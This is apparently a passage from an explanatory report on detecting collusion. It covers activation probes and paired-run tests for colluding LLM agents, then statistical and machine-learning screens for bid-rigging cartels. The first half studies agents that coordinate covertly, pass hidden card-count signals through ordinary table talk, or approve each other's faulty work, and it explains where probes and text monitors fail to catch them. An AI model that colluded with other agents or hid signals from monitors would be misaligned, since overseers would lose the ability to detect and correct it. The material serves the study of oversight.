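### Combining probes across agents

Agents that coordinate may write nothing suspicious, or hide signals in ordinary text. An operator with access to the models can then examine their activations, the numbers they compute internally while they write. Rose and colleagues do this with activation probes, small classifiers that read these numbers. They trained a probe to separate agents with an instruction to collude from honest agents in the same discussions. If $z_j$ is the list of agent $j$'s activations, adjusted to a common scale, the agent's score is

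$$s_j = z_j \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the direction that best separated the two groups in training. A higher score means that the agent's internal state is more like a colluder's.

The operator then has to combine the scores into a single figure for the group. Rose and colleagues tried five ways of doing so. Two of them are the peak and the split, calculated here from four agents' scores in descending order:

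$$S_{\text{peak}} = s_{[1]} \qquad S_{\text{split}} = \frac{s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}}{2}$$

If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0, the peak is 2.1 and the split is 1.9. If the agents are discussing a fraud case and the topic raises every score by 1, the peak rises to 3.1, which might cause a false alarm. The split is still 1.9 because the subtraction removes what all the agents share. The split has the same weakness as subtracting the average price of 20 petrol stations. If all four agents collude and their scores rise equally, the split is zero. Another of the five methods measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the scores.

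Rose and colleagues tested these methods on NARCBench, a benchmark they built with four openly available models. The probes learned from committees of four agents that voted on 50 different questions. In the collusion runs, two agents agreed in a private channel to steer the vote. The researchers then applied the probes without retraining to two new settings:

- **Hidden signals.** Four agents play blackjack. One keeps track of the cards and passes the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk, using a code that the two have agreed in advance.
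- **Other kinds of sabotage.** Six types of task include approving bad computer code and slanting news reports.

In the blackjack games, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which judged only the text, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committees. The sabotage tasks were harder, and for one model the best method had a recall of only 38 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That figure is imprecise because, with only 36 honest runs to test on, a 1 per cent rate effectively allows no false positives.

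The best method also varied between models and tasks. An operator would have to choose one before knowing which would work, so the results for the best method are somewhat optimistic.

Real agents may collude without being told to. Rose and colleagues tested this case with two agents that check each other's work. A software fault prevented the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, but they approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. They put the collusion into words in only two of those. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them were no better than chance.

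The probes therefore transferred only partly to emergent collusion, which arises without an instruction. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have shown poor judgement. The software fault was a common shock, and two careless agents could have approved each other's work without colluding.

### Agents that refused to collude

The good results have a more basic problem. In the training data, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this with 2,500 simulated committee discussions, some of which included agents that refused to collude. These agents received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go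 along.

One of the detectors they tested was AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 19 per cent of ordinary agents, but it also flagged 85 per cent of refusers and 76 per cent of agents that had used a private channel for an honest purpose. The NARCBench training method did no better, with an AUROC of 0.46 for separating colluders from refusers on the new data.

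Colluders are so easy to tell from ordinary agents that an analyst hardly needs the activations. A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, message count and committee size separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC was only 0.54 when the classifier had to separate colluders from refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the innocent examples. The probe separated refusers from colluders perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but the refusers' prompts contained the extra sentence, so it could have detected that sentence instead of the agents' decisions. To check, they took the same public messages, removed the instruction and the private conversation from the text given to the model, and recorded the activations again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In similar tests with two larger models and with a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and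 0.80.

The probe had never been trained on text with the instruction removed, which may explain some of this fall. Another comparison avoids that problem by using runs in which the colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted as instructed. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the probe still flagged 59 per cent of these runs, compared with 90 per cent of the runs in which the colluders acted on the instruction.

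Mohsin and Rahman found another circular comparison in tests that score a discussion after the vote. If collusion counts as successful only when every colluder votes for the chosen option, the votes are already part of what the test is trying to detect. A rule that flagged any discussion with a vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.99, but it detected nothing before the vote. NARCBench also scores its committee discussions after the vote.

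Probes can also seem better than text monitors when the text contains little to find. In 57 per cent of the attempts to collude, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier given labels for every agent's position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The probe trained with refusers caught 86 per cent, largely because the model's activations reflected an instruction that was not in the public messages. Such a probe could still be useful if an attacker had slipped the instruction to an agent without the operator's knowledge, but an operator who can read the prompts would not need a probe to find it.

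### Evidence of the decision itself

The activations seem to contain some information about the agents' choices. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. By a strict standard, 674 agents joined and 560 refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate them could not rely on the instruction. The table compares this "decision probe" with the one trained on instructed colluders and refusers.

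| AUROC for separating | Probe trained on instructed agents | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same agents, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join from agents that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The figure of 0.73 is the best evidence that a signal of the decision remains without the instruction, but the signal is too weak for a reliable alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the decision probe caught 19 per cent of attempts before the vote. Adding more kinds of innocent agents to its training raised this to 45 per cent, but adding more agents that had joined did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind.

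Mohsin and Rahman also ran an experiment in which no prompt mentioned collusion. They trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on honest coordinators' replies, then gave both the same honest instructions. The copy trained on colluders voted for the unsupported option 96 per cent of the time, and the other never did. The probe trained on instructed agents separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe did so with an AUROC of 0.93. Both probes also worked on public messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the option.

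This shows that the probes can detect more than an instruction in the prompt, although they may have detected traces of the colluders' wording rather than a goal. They also performed worse as alarms than the AUROCs suggest. At the thresholds chosen earlier, the probe trained on instructed agents flagged every colluding run but also 21 per cent of the runs with the honest copy. The decision probe flagged no honest runs but caught only 14 per cent of the colluding ones.

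Mohsin and Rahman also changed the activations directly. When they erased the direction used by the probe trained on instructed agents, collusion succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts instead of 41 per cent. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the probe's direction to the activations of agents that refused to collude did not make them collude. They think the direction may represent having a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, more than the decision to act on that goal.

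None of these experiments establishes how well probes detect collusion that develops by itself. The probe trained on instructed agents had an AUROC of 0.50 on published discussions from the setting where agents check each other's work. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 on the same discussions, because the agents colluded openly.

### The same task with and without a private channel

An operator can also rerun AI agents under changed circumstances and compare the results, which a market regulator can seldom do with human bidders. For example, rerunning a discussion without a particular message could show whether that message caused a harmful action. Rose and colleagues would ideally require this causal link before calling behaviour collusion.

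*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used paired runs to test what happens when two members of a cooperative team get a private channel. In one task, agents with different skills divide up software work for the benefit of the whole team. The researchers ran each problem once with only a public channel and once with a private channel added for two agents chosen at random. The problem and instructions were otherwise the same, and did not suggest collusion.

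They measured each agent's regret, which is how much more reward the agent could have earned by changing its own action while the others kept theirs:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's action, $x_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $r_i$ is the agent's reward. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the others have an average regret of 3 and the pair has 1, the advantage is 2. The effect of the private channel is then

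$$D = A_{\text{private}} - A_{\text{public}}$$

where the two terms are the pair's advantage in the two runs. A problem that happens to favour the pair should do so in both runs, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared influence without anyone having to measure it. Chance differences remain, because a language model can respond differently to the same problem, so the researchers averaged over many runs.

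They tested 19 models on ten problems each. A language model also read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Effect of adding a private channel | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for collusive talk | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Pair's advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The private channel therefore led to more talk that the judge rated as collusive, but to no detectable average gain for the pair. Nakamura and colleagues also report that the advantage rose for 58 per cent of the models (11 of 19). If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for at least 11 models about a third of the time.

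They followed up on one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 problems, and its advantage rose by an average of 2.18 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had chosen this model because its advantage rose a lot in the first test. The 50 problems included the original ten, so the runs that led them to choose it probably counted again. A fairer test would use only new problems. They describe the result as exploratory.

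The higher ratings may not all reflect collusion either. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues quote, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work, which would help the whole team. The judge's ratings agreed moderately well with three people's ratings on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, but less well on questions about influencing or deceiving other agents.

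The private channel also gave the pair an extra chance to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. A useful comparison would be a second channel that the whole team could read. If the pair gained just as much from that channel, secrecy would not be the cause.

When the researchers explicitly told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the pair's advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. But some agents made plans in conversation to collude and then often did not act on them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on the model Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else. An operator who read only their messages would have overestimated the effect on the team.

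## Setting the alarm threshold and counting the errors

Correlations, regret estimates and probe outputs are all scores, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to justify action. Suppose an authority has 10,000 cases to check, such as tenders or groups of AI agents, and 100 of them involve coordination. The table compares two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
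| Recall | 95% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Coordinated cases flagged | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Innocent cases flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 16% | 31% |

A recall of 95 per cent with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent sounds accurate, but about five flags in six would be wrong, because there are 99 innocent cases for every coordinated one. If $\pi$ is the base rate (the share of all cases that are coordinated), $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate, then

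$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

At the looser threshold, precision would be 68 per cent if one case in ten were coordinated, and 2 per cent if one in 1,000 were.

The stricter threshold has higher precision but misses 55 coordinated cases instead of 5. The looser one catches 50 more of them but raises 396 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a cartel can be very costly. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) estimates that the Ticino road-building cartel raised prices by at least 45 per cent. A false alarm does little harm by comparison if the flag only leads an official to reread some bids, but it does much more if the flag leads to a raid on a company or closes someone's account.

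### Testing many pairs at once

A group of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs. If nobody coordinates, a test at the 5 per cent level will still flag about 25,000 of them. False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated over time. An authority that tests one town every day with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent has a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the days are independent.

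Family-wise control limits the probability of even one false alarm. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated probability by the number of tests. For 499,500 pairs and a 5 per cent limit, a pair raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.0000001. A permutation test would have to shuffle the data about 10 million times to produce a value that small.

False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

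$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value and $q$ is the tolerated share, say 5 per cent. It then flags the $k$ pairs with the smallest values. Suppose 100 coordinated pairs have p-values below 0.00001. About five innocent pairs will also be that low by chance. The 105th smallest value is then about 0.00001, just under the limit of 0.0000105, so the procedure flags all 105 pairs. Its cut-off is about 100 times looser than Bonferroni's.

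False-discovery control suits an authority that wants a list of leads, and family-wise control suits one that will publicly accuse everyone on the list. Both need p-values that are correct for innocent pairs. In the earlier example, where the controls missed a fifth of the common shock, the estimates for innocent pairs were 17 standard errors from zero after 10,000 rounds, so no correction for multiple testing would keep those pairs off the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's standard guarantee of false-discovery control also requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way, and pairs that share an agent may not meet this condition. A version that allows for any dependence makes the cut-off about 14 times stricter here.

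Corrections also reduce recall, so *Swimming in Dark Water* based its main results on uncorrected p-values when it reapplied Bajari and Ye's two tests to the Ticino cartel.

| Pairs of firms that failed | Cartel years | After the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

About five failures in 103 would be unsurprising among honest firms, so the tests did detect something during the cartel. But these counts are hard to turn into an alarm for the whole market. Imhof suggested in 2017 that an authority should consider a deeper investigation if at least half of the pairs fail one of the two tests. On the newer figures, that rule would have missed the cartel and raised an alarm after it ended. The later sample has only 40 tenders, so the 54 per cent is imprecise, but the example shows why it is risky to choose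 a round number before measuring how often innocent markets exceed it.

### Calibrating on innocent cases

An analyst can set the threshold without a null model by collecting scores from cases known to be innocent and choosing a value near the top of their range. If a new innocent case is equally likely to rank anywhere among 99 earlier ones, it has a 1 per cent chance of scoring higher than all of them. Researchers used this method to set a threshold for correlated bids among Ethereum's block builders.

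Calibrating the threshold requires many separate cases. Ten thousand pairs of accounts that all reacted to one news story count as only one case, because they share the same shock. With few cases, the false-positive rate is uncertain even if there are no false alarms. For example, no false alarms in the 36 honest runs of one activation-probe test would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 8 per cent.

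Calibration fails when a new shock makes innocent agents more alike than any past shock did. Suppose innocent scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1 per cent of them exceed. If an unusually large shock then raises every innocent score by 1, the false-positive rate rises to 9.2 per cent, and 9,900 innocent cases produce about 915 false alarms instead of 99. Even if the test catches all 100 coordinated cases, precision is only about 10 per cent.

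Thresholds taken from past cartels can also fail to detect new ones. One example is the screen for clustered bids that did better than Bajari and Ye's tests in Ticino. Economists at COMCO, the Swiss competition authority, developed it, and it requires two things:

- The standard deviation of the bids must be less than 6 per cent of their mean.
- The gap between the two lowest bids must be larger than the standard deviation of the losing bids.

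Bids of 100, 105, 106 and 107 meet both conditions. Their standard deviation is 3 per cent of the mean, and the gap of 5 between the two lowest bids is five times the standard deviation of the losing bids. Bids of 100, 103, 112 and 121 meet neither condition.

Wallimann and colleagues found that this rule correctly classified 85 per cent of both rigged and honest tenders in Ticino, one of the two cases used to choose the thresholds. When they applied it to two other Swiss cartels, in See-Gaster and Graubünden, it flagged only 33 per cent of the tenders in which every bidder belonged to the cartel, although it still cleared 90 per cent of honest tenders. Fitting new thresholds to these cartels raised overall accuracy from 62 to 82 per cent, but an investigator could not have done this in advance because it requires knowing which tenders were rigged.

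### Classifiers trained on known cartels

Machine learning can combine many such statistics. Wallimann and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees to classify a tender as rigged or not. They calculated each statistic for every possible group of three or four bids in a tender, because honest bids can hide a cartel's pattern. A tender with six bids has 20 groups of three and 15 of four, and some of these may contain only the cartel's bids. The classifier uses the mean, median, minimum and maximum of each statistic over these groups.

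For complete cartels, their best model had a recall of 83 per cent and a false-positive rate of 17 per cent. For tenders with at least two cartel members and at least one outsider, the figures were 71 and 35 per cent. These results may be optimistic, because the training and test data came from the same cartels, and all the honest tenders came after the cartels ended. The model also used contract size and the number of bids, so it may have partly learned what kinds of contracts the cities and cantons offered in different years.

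*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) classified groups of firms instead of tenders. Its accuracy was 87 to 90 per cent in Switzerland and 92 to 95 per cent in Okinawa, Japan, according to Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, who note that it did not test models from one country on another. They did so themselves, with a network that links tenders. The strength of a link depends on how close together the tenders took place and on the overlap between their bidders:

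$$J_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of firms that bid in both tenders}}{\text{number of firms that bid in either tender}}$$

If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E for another, the overlap is 3/5. The classifier combines each tender's own bid statistics with those of the tenders linked to it. A cartel that behaves unusually in one tender may therefore still stand out.

Imhof and colleagues trained the network on all but one market and tested it on the market left out. Average accuracy over eight Swiss and Okinawan markets was 91 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a method that examined each tender separately. But the 91 per cent came from the best of many settings, whose results ranged from 79 to 91 per cent, and they chose that setting by its performance on the test markets. When they included Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the best average was 84 per cent.

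The average combines very different results from different markets. In Finland, the classifier flagged 98 of 310 competitive tenders. In California, where no authority has uncovered bid rigging, it flagged 78 of 1,245. On Ohio's school milk contracts, it did worse than chance, flagging 22 per cent of the collusive tenders and 27 per cent of the others. Most of the Ohio tenders had only three bids, and cartel members may often have agreed not to bid at all.

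Links between tenders can also lead the classifier to keep flagging firms after they stop colluding. In a Swiss market where every firm had belonged to the cartel, the eight-market version flagged 18 of the 38 tenders held after the cartel ended. Imhof and colleagues think links to the same firms' rigged tenders caused these false alarms.

Other recent results also vary by market. *Complementary Bidding and Cartel Detection* (Buri, Aaltio and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier machine-learning screen on two Nordic asphalt cartels. The screen gave a significantly higher probability of collusion during the cartel period for only one cartel. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) extends such screens to electricity, but one of its datasets has only 37 tenders.

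Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Public procurement cartels*, using 73 proven cartels from seven European countries. They labelled every contract that a convicted firm won during the cartel as collusive, and every contract it won afterwards as competitive. Their random forest had an AUROC of 0.90 when the test contracts came from cartels that were also in the training data, 0.66 when the cartels were new to the classifier, and 0.58 when the countries were new. Investigators looking for unknown cartels should expect results closer to the lower figures.

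The next table shows what some of these error rates would mean if 1 per cent of contracts were collusive.

| Test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallimann and colleagues, complete cartels | 83% | 17% | 5% |
| Wallimann and colleagues, incomplete cartels | 71% | 35% | 2% |
| Imhof and colleagues, best Swiss market | 93% | 0.6% | 59% |
| Imhof and colleagues, Finland | 82% | 32% | 3% |
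| Fazekas and colleagues, cartels in the training data | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Fazekas and colleagues, new cartels | Not reported | 43% | At most 2% |

The 59 per cent figure depends on a single false alarm among 154 honest tenders. Fazekas and colleagues report 80 per cent precision for cartels in the training data, but 40 per cent of their test contracts were collusive.

The same problem affects their estimate that about a third of public contracts in the seven countries went to firms that may have colluded. They applied the classifier to 3.3 million contracts, and the top third had a predicted probability of collusion above 64 per cent. Such probabilities depend on the mix of contracts in the training data, where 42 per cent were collusive. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying the odds:

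$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

A probability of 64 per cent then becomes 21 per cent if one contract in ten is collusive, and 2 per cent if one in 100 is. Even these figures assume that the classifier works equally well on firms that never joined a cartel, but its training data contained no such firms.

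Nobody knows the true base rate, and it can be very high in some places. In Graubünden, the cartel allocated 70 to 80 per cent of the value of public road contracts for several years. At a base rate of 75 per cent, the classifier for complete cartels would have a precision of 94 per cent.

### What known cases leave out

A classifier can learn only from cases that someone discovered, and these may differ from the rest. *Swimming in Dark Water* cites estimates that a cartel's chance of detection and conviction is around 10 to 20 per cent a year. In an invented example, half of all cartels are careless and half careful. Authorities catch 30 per cent of the careless ones and 3 per cent of the careful ones, while a classifier detects 90 per cent of the careless ones and 20 per cent of the careful ones. Its recall would be 84 per cent on the cartels that authorities caught, but only 49 per cent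 on those they missed.

How a case came to light matters too. Ticino attracted attention after local politicians complained about high prices. COMCO opened the See-Gaster case mainly because of its own statistical screen, so a researcher who tests similar screens on See-Gaster is partly testing them on a cartel that was found with such a screen. Labels for online campaigns have a similar weakness because platforms supply them. Mannocci and colleagues point out that Reddit has published only a few campaigns, and that it is unclear whether it identified others.

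The innocent labels can also be wrong. Imhof and colleagues' classifier flagged 36 of 143 supposedly competitive tenders in one Okinawan market, where they suspect bid rigging had continued. If so, some of those flags were correct. But anyone could defend a poor classifier this way, so the suspicion needs evidence from outside the classifier, such as documents or testimony.

### Choosing a threshold and a response

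Someone who wants to use a screen could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what a flag will lead to, then estimate the cost of a miss and of a false alarm. If a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $A$, it is worth flagging a case when the probability of coordination exceeds $A/(A+M)$. For a miss that costs eight times as much, this is 11 per cent.
2. Test the screen on innocent shocks that played no part in building it, including the largest available. Keep each shock entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If a new shock is larger than any of these, treat the measured false-positive rate as unknown.
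3. Report the number of flags, recall and the false-positive rate with their uncertainty, and precision for several plausible base rates.
4. Repeat the test regularly. Fazekas and colleagues expect accuracy to drift as firms adapt and reporting formats change.

A second test can raise precision a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The looser threshold in the opening example produced 95 correct flags and 495 false ones. With unrelated errors, a second test with a recall of 45 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would leave about 43 correct flags and 5 false ones, a precision of 90 per cent. But if the same news story causes both tests to err in a fifth of the 495 innocent cases, 99 false flags remain and precision is 30 per cent. Ownership records or messages are therefore more useful for a second check than another measure of similar timing.

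The response can become more severe as the evidence improves.

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One flag from a screen with low precision | Look for a common shock or a shared owner, and collect more data |
| Repeated flags for the same group in new data, with no known shock to explain them | Ask for an explanation and records, or impose a reversible check such as a CAPTCHA |
| Separate evidence of contact or common control | Open a formal investigation, or suspend accounts with a right of appeal |
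| Proof of everything the relevant law or rule requires | Impose a sanction |

The See-Gaster case went through similar stages. COMCO's economists screened seven years of tenders from the canton of St. Gallen, and COMCO opened an investigation of six firms in 2013. It later added two firms that the screen had missed, one because it had not bid in the canton's tenders and the other because it was too small to stand out. The investigators established that the firms had met once or twice a month and circulated a table of upcoming contracts, in which each firm starred the ones it wanted. In 2016 COMCO fined the firms more than 5 million Swiss francs in total.

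The first evidence often comes from a whistleblower or a cartel member seeking leniency. They may have attended only some of the meetings, and *Swimming in Dark Water* recommends using screens to estimate how far the cartel extended. A tender flagged at that stage is also more likely to have been rigged, because the base rate is higher. If a tip makes it 30 per cent likely that any given tender in a market was rigged, the classifier for complete cartels has a precision of 68 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent.
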